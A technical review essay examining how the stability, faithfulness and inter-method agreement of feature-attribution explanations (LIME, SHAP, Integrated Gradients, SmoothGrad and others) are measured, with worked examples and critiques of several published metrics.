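Some researchers instead call an attribution stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the attribution selected. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) give an example in which LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for a network to predict "loggerhead sea turtle". When three more patches are visible, the network predicts "coral reef".

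Their definition treats an attribution as a set α of selected features, such as the top 25%, and masks everything else. The attribution is hard-stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. Soft stability instead measures how often this happens:

τᵣ = the probability that f(x masked to α′) and f(x masked to α) give the same label

where α′ is a random set that contains α and at most r more features. A sufficient subset only has to produce the prediction on its own, whereas a soft-stable one also has to keep producing it as most combinations of other features return.

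Sampling can estimate this probability for any model. With 150 random sets, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of the true rate, however many features the input has. If 22 random sets all keep the prediction, one can be 90% confident that at most about 10% of the possible additions change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but hard stability requires that none of the possible additions change the prediction.

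The definition compares predictions on masked inputs, so it does not require the selected features to produce the same label as the full image. An explanation could reliably lead the model to a wrong label and still have a high stability rate. A separate check on the full input would rule this out.

In their tests with image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods. LIME was also the most sensitive method in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's digit experiment. These results are compatible because LIME's scores can change when the image changes slightly, even if the model's prediction usually stays the same when more of the image is added to the regions LIME selects.

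### How the distance decides the verdict

Most of these metrics compare two lists of scores. Suppose a method gives three features the scores (0.50, 0.26, 0.24), and after a small change it gives them (0.50, 0.24, 0.26).

| Measure | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | the directions of the two lists of scores | 0.999 |
| Spearman correlation | each feature's rank | 0.5 |
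| Kendall correlation | the order of each pair of features | 0.33 |
| Top-2 overlap | the share of the two highest features in common | 0.5 |

The explanation has hardly changed by cosine similarity, but it appears quite unstable by the other measures. The rank measures don't take into account that the two swapped features had almost the same score. Still, someone who reads only the top two features will see a different explanation, which cosine similarity doesn't reflect. Rank measures can also miss a large change. If the scores go from (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the first feature no longer dominates, but the order stays the same, so every rank measure gives 1. Cosine similarity falls to 0.74.

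Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, show how much this matters for LIME on text. They replaced words with near-synonyms without changing the model's label, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to a chosen threshold. In one description of heartburn, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The table gives the similarity of the two explanations for that text. It also gives the success rate of attacks on a dataset of patients' symptoms at a 50% threshold, before and after they allowed for synonyms.

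| Measure | Similarity in the heartburn example | Successful attacks | After allowing for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.72 | 98% | 8% |
| Kendall | 0.10 | 100% | 96% |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.50 | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 8% | 0% |

The Jaccard index is the number of words two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves between the lists. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on. It weights the comparison at depth d by p^(d−1), so a smaller p gives more weight to the top-ranked words.

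Burger and colleagues describe their Kendall measure as counting pairs of words in reversed order, but their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the top word in a list of six moves to the bottom, every position changes and the similarity is 0, whereas the usual Kendall correlation would be 0.33. In the heartburn example, only the first of the six words shown keeps its position, which fits the low score of 0.10. The near-certain success of these attacks may therefore be weak evidence about the ordinary Kendall correlation.

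With rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, Burger and colleagues found the same attack success rate, 24%, for similarity thresholds of 50% and 60%. The rates match because both thresholds test whether the attack displaced the top word. Two long lists have a similarity of at least about 0.69 if their top word is the same and at most 0.5 if it differs, so an attack that reordered every word except the first would fail at either threshold.

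Some of the instability measured by the Jaccard index and the footrule comes directly from the attack's word substitutions. Once the attack has replaced "vomit" with "puked", no explanation of the new text can list "vomit". Burger and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for synonyms, which removed most of the attack's successes on these two measures. The correction may give too much credit, because they judged synonyms by the similarity of word embeddings. They acknowledge that even "good" and "frog" would probably get some credit.

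*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), an earlier study by Burger, Chen and Le, favours rank-biased overlap because it gives more weight to the top features and changes smoothly. In a simulation with 50,000 reorderings of 50 features, the other measures gave a similarity of zero for more than half. If the reorderings were random, this is expected for the Spearman and Kendall correlations, since about half of random orderings have a correlation of zero or less. For someone who reads only the top few words of an explanation, the extra weight on those words is the better reason to choose rank-biased overlap.

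### How the neighbours decide the verdict

A stability score also depends on which inputs count as similar. With text, a search that has to meet a strict threshold can lose the original meaning. In one example from Burger and colleagues, the search changed a patient's sentence about trying painkillers to include "I ai strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers". A change in the explanation of such a text is weak evidence that the explanation method is unstable.

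Small noise in an image can change the prediction as well as the explanation. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about 50% of the noisy copies. When they raised the limit to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Metrics that require the predicted label to stay the same would discard the misclassified copies, but the remaining ones may still be close to a change of label, where the model may behave differently. These figures come from a single image, so they don't show how common the problem is.

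Kiourti and colleagues' remedy is to choose neighbours by the model's output as well as by the input. An image x̃ counts as similar to x if it lies within a distance ρ of x and its logit for the predicted class is within δ of the original logit. Their output-similarity robustness is

OSR(x) = the average of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ over similar images x̃

and lower is better. To produce similar images, they train a generative adversarial network for each original image. One part of this network creates images, and the other tries to tell them apart from copies of the original. Additional terms in the training objective control the predicted class and its logit.

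Kiourti and colleagues compared attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, but the ranking from an existing sensitivity metric, which takes its neighbours from the training data, differed between them. On CIFAR-10, that metric ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. They conclude that OSR's assessment of an explanation method does not depend on how well the model was trained.

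A constant ranking is weak evidence for this. OSR uses raw distances between scores, so a method that produces larger scores will tend to get a worse OSR on any network. Unless the scores are first put on the same scale, the constant ranking could partly reflect the size of each method's scores. Repeating the comparison with every map rescaled to length 1 would test this.

The neighbours are also less similar than the definition suggests. The images shown have a δ of 5. In a two-class model where the other logit stays at 0, a fall in the predicted logit from 6 to 1 lowers the confidence from 99.8% to 73%. The published training objective also penalises an image if its logit has fallen by less than δ, but not if it has fallen by more, which would push the logits apart, the opposite of the stated aim. But Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stay within δ, so either other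 terms in the objective prevent larger falls or the code differs from the published formula.

A model can give the same output for different reasons. For example, max(x₁, x₂) can have the same value on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, but x₁ determines it on one side and x₂ on the other. The gradient correctly changes across the line, and OSR counts that change as instability. Matching the outputs removes one source of unfair comparison, but a change in the explanation may still reflect a change in how the model reached its answer.

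### How the metrics rank the same methods

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, compared two stability metrics, the Lipschitz estimate and local surrogate stability, on the same network and the same 50 images. Local surrogate stability takes two inputs and uses the attribution for each to predict the model's output at the midpoint between them, as a slope predicts the height of a nearby point on a hill. It then divides the difference between the two predictions by the distance between the inputs.

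The surrogate metric allows an explanation to change when the model's behavior does. For f(x) = x², the slope is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 2. The tangent lines at these two points both predict a value of 3 at the midpoint x = 2, so the surrogate metric gives a perfect score of 0. The true value there is 4, so the two predictions can agree and still be wrong.

Xu-Darme and colleagues chose the neighbours either at random or by an adversarial search for images that lowered the logit of the predicted class. Lower scores are better in every column.

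| Method | Lipschitz, random | Lipschitz, adversarial | Surrogate, random | Surrogate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| ML-FEM | 1.86 | 8.20 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |

Grad-CAM and ML-FEM build their maps from the activity of the network's convolutional layers. Fake-CAM is a control that returns the same map for every image, so it scores best on the Lipschitz estimate and worst on the surrogate metric. With adversarial neighbours, Grad-CAM scores best among the real methods on the Lipschitz estimate, but Integrated Gradients scores best on the surrogate metric.

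The choice of neighbours also reverses some rankings. By the Lipschitz estimate, the gradient is more stable than Integrated Gradients and ML-FEM when the neighbours are random, but less stable than both when they are adversarial. The differences with adversarial neighbours are small compared with the variation between images, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad both have an adversarial surrogate score of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.69, although their Lipschitz estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. One likely reason is that their attribution scores are too small to affect the predicted output. The metric would then measure only how much the model's output changed, and a blank map would get the same result.

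SmoothGrad's poor Lipschitz estimates are surprising, because averaging should make the gradient more stable. Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged only 10 noisy copies of the image per map, while Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change after 50. If each map used new random noise, two SmoothGrad maps would differ partly because of that noise, and dividing by the very small distance between the images would magnify the difference.

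SmoothGrad also does badly when the model changes. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues measured a ReCo of 0.02 for SmoothGrad, 0.20 for the plain gradient and 0.59 for RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. Agarwal and colleagues had found SmoothGrad the most stable method on their tabular data. Averaging over noisy copies of an input makes the map less dependent on the exact input, but it does not make separately trained networks rely on the same pixels.

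## Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

A stability score compares explanations with each other, while faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the model. Using stability as evidence of faithfulness therefore requires an argument that connects the two. The usual one has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model treats similar inputs in similar ways.
2. A faithful explanation reflects how the model treats an input.
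3. Therefore, a faithful explanation changes little between similar inputs.

If both premises are true, an explanation that changes a lot between similar inputs is unfaithful. It does not follow that a stable explanation is faithful, which is what people who report a good stability score usually want to conclude.

### The best case for stability

The argument is strongest when only the random seed changes. The model and input stay the same, so the first premise is true by definition. If two LIME runs give the same word scores of 0.4 and −0.1, at least one score is a poor estimate of whatever LIME is supposed to measure.

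Passing a stability test can be evidence that a method is faithful, though not proof, and that evidence is weaker the more often unfaithful methods also pass. Suppose half of the available methods are faithful, and 90% of the faithful ones pass. If only 10% of the unfaithful ones pass, then 90% of the methods that pass are faithful. If 80% of the unfaithful ones pass, that figure drops to 53%, barely above the 50% before the test.

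*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating models by explanations of their internal workings as well as by benchmark scores. Several interpretations can fit the same behaviour, and Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that requiring robustness should help to find the faithful ones, because an interpretation that fits a few examples by accident should stop fitting as conditions vary.

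Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. Suppose one neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man with another job, or about a female doctor, would show which one it responds to.

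This is a good test, but it compares an interpretation with what the neuron actually does, while the usual stability metrics only compare one explanation with another. On sentences like those in the training data, both interpretations would be perfectly stable. Lee and colleagues call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation. They note that both interpretations of the neuron are reproducible, and that the only way to decide between them is to test their different predictions about new kinds of input.

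### Where the argument fails

The first premise fails when a model switches between rules. Suppose a lending model uses only debt if an applicant earns less than 30,000 a year, and only savings otherwise. It approves two applicants with the same debts and savings, one earning 29,990 and the other 30,010. A faithful explanation should credit low debt for the first applicant and high savings for the second. A stability metric would penalise this change and give a better score to an explanation that credited debt in both cases.

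Decision trees and models built from many trees work by switching at thresholds like this. The same can happen in neural networks. For example, Ju and colleagues' two-part classifier kept its prediction but selected entirely different words.

The reverse inference fails even when both premises are true. Suppose a faithful method gives one applicant's income a score of 0.5, debt 0.3 and age 0. If we move every applicant's scores to the next feature, this applicant's income gets 0, debt gets 0.5 and age gets 0.3. The new explanations are wrong, but the straight-line distance, cosine similarity and rank correlation between any two of them are the same as before, because these measures do not depend on the order of the features. The faithful method and its scrambled version therefore get identical stability scores.

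A method that returns the same explanation for every input has a local Lipschitz estimate and a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible values. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant, vacuous explanation is optimal for their sensitivity metric. Fake-CAM had perfect Lipschitz scores because it always returns the same map.

The stability score compares explanations with each other without checking them against the model, so a constant explanation gets the same score whether it is right or wrong. For example, the gradient of f = 2x₁ + x₂ is (2, 1) at every input, which is exactly how the model responds. A method that always returned (1, 2) or (0, 0) would be wrong but just as stable.

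### Replacing the model with a random one

Nobody is likely to use a constant explanation by mistake, but a real method may depend heavily on the image and very little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, in stages from the output layer back to the input, and recomputing the saliency map at each stage. The randomised network has lost what it learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining that learning.

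Randomising the network's upper layers changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, as expected. It left the maps from guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, much the same. These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines in an image without using any trained model. Such a filter would seem perfectly stable when the network was retrained.

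The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. Both methods multiply gradients by the image or by its difference from a baseline, so the outline of the object remained visible. Rank correlations of the scores' absolute values stayed high, but correlations that included the signs fell to near zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can influence these results. For example, if an image's only information is a white digit on a black background, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. Their similarity then comes partly from the images. Some of the earlier conclusions did not hold on simple tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed, and they argue that those conclusions may reflect the tasks more than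 the methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raise two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, uninformative maps, in which the pixels' scores are uncorrelated, do very well in the test. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the activity below them unchanged. If a channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image) was very active before, it will probably still contribute strongly to the output. Even a good map may therefore change only partly. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

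The randomisation test is useful for finding methods that hardly depend on the trained weights. It also detects constant explanations, while a stability test detects fresh random noise. But an explanation can pass both tests and still be wrong. The scrambled explanations of the lending model are as stable as the originals, and randomising the model changes them just as much if the comparison uses distances or ranks.

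### Why some methods lose the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain in *When Explanations Lie* how an explanation method can lose information about a network's later layers. The methods they study send relevance scores backwards from the output to the input, multiplying them by a matrix at each layer. An ordinary gradient is computed in a similar way, but its matrices contain both positive and negative numbers. Some of these methods divide each unit's relevance among its inputs using only their positive contributions, so their matrices contain no negative numbers.

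Suppose each layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The scores start at (1, 0) to explain class A and at (0, 1) to explain class B. The last two columns show what happens if the matrix's top right entry is −0.4 instead.

| Layers passed | Class A, no negatives | Class B, no negatives | Class A, one negative | Class B, one negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
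| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.48 | −0.48, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | −0.07, 0.37 | −0.37, −0.07 |

Without negative numbers, the explanations for the two classes are almost identical after three layers. With one negative entry, they remain at right angles.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Such a matrix can be written as cγᵀ, so multiplying it by the starting scores r gives

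c(γᵀr)

The part in brackets is a single number, so changing r can make the whole map stronger or weaker but cannot change the pattern c. The pattern depends on the image and the early layers. The later layers affect only the map's overall strength, and that effect disappears when software rescales the map for display.

Most of the modified methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, were insensitive to the later layers, though DeepLIFT was an exception. The later layers combine simple visual patterns into evidence for a particular class, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot show why the network chose one class over another. Such a map can still be very stable, because retraining the later layers would hardly change it.

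### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in what they call the Explanation Reliability Index. For an input x with explanation e(x), it is

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

where Δ(x), the drift, is the average distance between e(x) and the explanations after small changes. A drift of 0 gives a score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. Separate versions cover random noise, near-duplicate features (such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit), successive versions of a model, gradual shifts in the data and adjacent time steps.

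The three main datasets covered electrical activity in the brain (EEG), movements recorded by smartphones, and Norwegian electricity demand. The table gives the reported drift values for the EEG data, where lower is better.

| Method | Noise | Duplicate features | Time | Model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
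| DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.026 | 0.968 |
| Permutation importance | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.475 | 0.832 |
| Random scores | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information and HSIC | 1 | 1 | 1 | not given |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that widely used methods have serious reliability failures and that random scores are extremely unstable. Random scores do badly in the first two columns but beat every common method in the last two. They also drift less over time than the common methods on the other two datasets. Newly generated random scores can't be that steady, so these columns probably reflect something else about the calculation.

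The smartphone results also report a drift of −0.2885 for SHAP between model versions. The paper defines drift as a distance, which cannot be negative, and this value would produce an index of 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1. At least some of the reported numbers therefore don't match the paper's definition of drift, so small differences between methods in these tables are not good evidence.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the output, and HSIC is another measure of statistical dependence. Both normally produce one number per feature for a whole dataset. They can show that temperature is related to electricity demand in general, but not why a model predicted high demand on a particular day. Sengupta and colleagues nevertheless rate both as nearly perfectly reliable.

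That credit follows from the definition of the index. If the same list of numbers accompanies every input, noise in one input cannot change the list, so the drift is 0 and the index is 1. The high score does not come from the values of 1 in the table. These are dependence scores rather than measured drift, according to a footnote, and a real drift of 1 would give an index of only 0.5.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how it used these measures. It describes estimating dependence separately around each input, which would produce explanations that vary, but elsewhere it calls the measures' attributions constant by definition. Their perfect score is trivial if the attributions are constant. Otherwise, the drift needs to be measured. In a smaller test on artificial data, mutual information scored 0.94 for noise, below the 0.99 for Integrated Gradients. Random scores got 0.75 in the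 same test, so a fairly high number on this scale can mean very little.

MCIR, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also has zero drift "by construction". It uses mutual information to reduce the weight of features that duplicate others. According to the paper, MCIR still responds to individual inputs because it reweights the attributions of another method. But if those attributions changed under noise, the reweighted ones would normally change too, and the drift would not be exactly zero.

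### Usefulness and the added condition

Sengupta and colleagues show the problem with constant explanations in a separate experiment. They compared gradient times input with three baselines. They measured each explanation's usefulness by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a simple model could account for using the features the explanation ranked highest.

| Explanation | Index over time | R² |
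|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.869 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.728 |
| Average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.228 |
| Constant | 1.00 | −0.0002 |

The least stable explanation was the most useful, and the two with perfect stability scores were the least useful. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They are right that it is not sufficient, but the table conflicts with the claim that it is necessary, since gradient times input was useful despite an index of 0.21 for reliability over time. A low score over time may also be appropriate, because inputs at adjacent time steps differ and the index does not adjust for how much.

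To exclude constant explanations from some of their proofs, they add a condition. Near an input x, there must be a positive constant c such that

d(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ c ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

for every nearby x′. In words, whenever the output changes, the explanation has to change by at least a fixed proportion of that amount. They then prove that no explanation can meet this condition and also be stable at a point where the model's output jumps. This is another way in which the first premise of the stability argument can fail.

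The condition is not part of the index, and it is a poor test of faithfulness. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient is correct but fails the condition because it never changes. The scrambled explanations of the lending model would pass whenever the originals did, since the distances are the same. An explanation could even pass by attributing the whole output to one feature that the model never uses.

Sengupta and colleagues say the index should complement measures of faithfulness, not replace them. Their test on CIFAR-10 photographs illustrates why both are necessary. Integrated Gradients scored 0.992 under noise and 0.987 across different versions of the model. But when they removed pixels in order of importance, the model's output did not fall steadily, and they suspect the method overemphasizes edges and textures. Removing pixels is an imperfect test, but it at least measures how the network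 responds.

### Averaging stability with faithfulness

A natural response is to measure both properties and combine them. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a trust score

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

where R is stability under noise and F is fidelity, their term for faithfulness. Both run from 0 to 1, and the weights are equal by default.

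When stability and fidelity are averaged into one score, high stability can make up for low fidelity. With equal weights, an explanation with a stability of 1.0 and a fidelity of 0.2 scores 0.6, the same as one with a stability of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.7. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving stability more weight when the audience is not technical. With a stability weight of α = 0.7, a constant explanation with no fidelity would score 0.7, while one with a stability of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.9 would score 0.62. People who can't check an explanation would then be more likely to receive an uninformative one.

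One study tested the score on data about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. To measure stability, the study scaled each explanation so that its scores added up to 1, then compared it with the explanations of ten noisy copies. SHAP's stability was 0.978 for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, the highest result in the study.

For some records, however, SHAP had given every feature a score of zero. These scores could not be scaled to add up to 1, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each, which gave all 83 features equal importance. If the explanation of a noisy copy is also blank, the two match exactly and their stability is 1. Constant explanations can therefore unintentionally raise a real method's stability score, although the researchers do report the blank explanations and treat them as a sign that the explanations have become uninformative.

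The fidelity formula has a more serious problem. It is

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and replacing features with their average values removes them. If removing the supposedly important features changes nothing, the formula gives 1. The accompanying text gives the opposite interpretation, that a value near 1 means a noticeable change. The published results follow the formula, since the values mostly fall as more features are removed.

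Their neural network results show the effect. The last row replaces F with 1 − F, so a larger change in the output counts as better fidelity.

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.694 | 0.738 |
| Average change in output after removing the top three features | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| Average fidelity, original formula | 0.764 | 0.885 |
| Trust score, original formula | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| Trust score, fidelity reversed | 0.465 | 0.427 |

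LIME's fidelity of 0.984 for its top three features means that removing them changed the network's output by only 1.6%, whereas removing SHAP's top three changed it by ten times as much. Ralinirina and colleagues take LIME's high score to mean that its features are important to the network, but such a small change suggests the opposite. If the score were reversed so that larger changes scored higher, SHAP would look more trustworthy than LIME.

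For XGBoost, fidelity was about 0.62 whether the researchers removed three features or 82. They attribute this to an overconfident model, and say that fidelity can no longer separate good explanations from bad ones in this case. Another possibility is that the model relies almost entirely on the top three features. Removing the rest would then make no difference, and the ranking would be good. Removing three random features would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

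Other ways of combining scores make a weak result easier to see. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest component alongside the average. The two explanations that both average 0.6 have lowest components of 0.2 and 0.5. But every component of their index measures some kind of stability, so a constant explanation can score perfectly on all of them. At least one component has to correctly compare the explanation with the model.

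### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023) examine in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* whether explanations lose faithfulness when SmoothGrad and similar methods make them more stable. They prove that an explanation's stability depends on the model's. If the model is stable, its explanations can be stable without losing faithfulness. Otherwise, averaging the model over nearby inputs gives more stable explanations, but these can be less faithful to the original model. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and find supporting evidence in experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network.

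A function with one fast-changing part shows how both effects arise:

f = x₁ + 0.3 sin(10x₂)

At x₂ = 0, the slope is 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. If SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the slope for x₁ stays at 1, while the slope for x₂ is multiplied by e^(−50σ²). The table also shows how fast the slope for x₂ can change, and the change in output it predicts for two increases in x₂. The true changes in output are 0.030 for an increase of 0.01 and 0.042 for an increase of 0.3.

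| σ | Slope for x₂ | Fastest change in that slope | Predicted for +0.01 | Predicted for +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30 | 0.030 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 18 | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

With σ = 0.3, the explanation is 90 times more stable than the plain gradient, but it makes x₂ look almost irrelevant. That is badly wrong for a tiny change in x₂, because the model responds to x₂ three times as strongly as to x₁. The explanation is much more accurate than the plain gradient when x₂ increases by 0.3, because the wave rises and falls again over that distance.

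This helps reconcile Tan and Tian's result with Yeh and colleagues' finding that the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and their measure of fidelity. That measure compares predicted and actual changes in the output for a chosen set of input changes. Some smoothing can make the predictions more accurate when the input changes are large, but when they are tiny, it mostly removes detail that the plain gradient had right. The amount of noise should therefore match the size of the input changes that the explanation is meant to describe. Choosing the amount that gives the best stability score would lead to ever more noise, until the slope for x₂ is zero everywhere and the explanation is constant.

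## How agreement between explanation methods is measured

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) developed six widely used agreement metrics in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, drawing on interviews with 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of the interviewees, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

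Nearly all of them (24) thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They compared the top features instead, which 21 called the most critical information. They also checked whether each top feature counted for or against the prediction (19 people), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). The six metrics therefore use only the ranks and signs of the scores.

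### Six metrics for one pair of explanations

The COMPAS dataset of criminal records has seven features. Suppose two methods explain why a model rated one defendant as high risk. The scores below are invented, and the ranks are based on their absolute values.

| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.40 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Age | −0.30 | 2 | −0.8 | 3 |
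| Length of jail stay | 0.20 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.15 | 4 | −0.6 | 4 |
| Charge degree | 0.10 | 5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Sex | 0.05 | 6 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Race | −0.02 | 7 | −0.5 | 5 |

Four of the metrics look only at the top k features of each explanation. With k = 5:

- Feature agreement is the number of features in both top-k sets, divided by k. A and B share four of their top five, which gives 0.8.
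- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both. Prior offences and reoffending qualify, which gives 0.4.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both. Reoffending fails, which leaves three features and gives 0.6.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign. Only prior offences qualify, which gives 0.2.

The other two metrics use a set of features that the user selects, here all seven:

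- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. The squared differences add up to 8, which gives 0.86.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. A and B agree on 18 of the 21 pairs, which also gives 0.86.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how the OpenXAI benchmark reuses all six names for metrics that compare an explanation with a known correct ranking. A feature agreement of 0.8 in OpenXAI measures correctness, whereas here it only means that two methods chose similar features.

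### What random rankings would score

Two unrelated rankings also agree to some extent by chance, and how much depends on the metric. The last two columns below are calculated rather than measured. They assume that both methods rank the seven features at random and that each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Metric | A and B | Average for random rankings | Random pairs that score at least as high as A and B |
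|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 52% |
| Rank agreement | 0.40 | 0.14 | 16% |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | 0.36 | 23% |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Rank correlation | 0.86 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.5% |

The average feature agreement of random rankings is k/n, or 5/7 here. No two rankings can score below 0.6, because two sets of five features chosen from seven must share at least three. Random rankings score 0.8 or higher about half the time, so a score of 0.8 is little evidence of similarity. The evidence that A and B are similar comes from the two metrics that use the whole ranking.

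The chance level for rank agreement is 1/n for any k. The chance levels for the two sign metrics are less certain because positive and negative scores are not equally likely in practice. If both methods give nearly every feature a positive score, chance sign agreement rises towards 0.71.

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the score is below 0.75, or below 0.50 for rank correlation. These thresholds are halfway between chance and perfect agreement for rank correlation and pairwise agreement. But 0.75 is barely above chance for feature agreement on COMPAS, and it is very strict for rank agreement. If two explanations differ only in the order of their top two features, their rank agreement is 0.6, which counts as non-trivial disagreement, although their rank correlation is 0.96.

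Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version of rank agreement that gives a shared feature partial credit of 1 − |difference in rank|/k. A and B score 0.72 on this version instead of 0.4. The researchers found somewhat less disagreement with softer metrics like this one, but the chance level is also higher, at 0.49 instead of 0.14.

*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) compares the words that matter most when a language model predicts the next word with those that matter most when researchers use the model to predict brain activity. The two sets overlapped only partly, but by more than the paper's chance baseline. Without that baseline, readers could not tell whether a small overlap was real or due to chance.

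### What the 2022 study found

Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to six kinds of model and four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from samples), the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The datasets were COMPAS, loan applications from German Credit, news texts from AG News, and photographs. To limit sampling noise, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommends.

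For a neural network trained on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other four metrics, but random rankings would also score highest on these two. The rank correlations are more informative. They were negative for several defendants in 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, meaning that the two methods tended to order those defendants' features in opposite ways.

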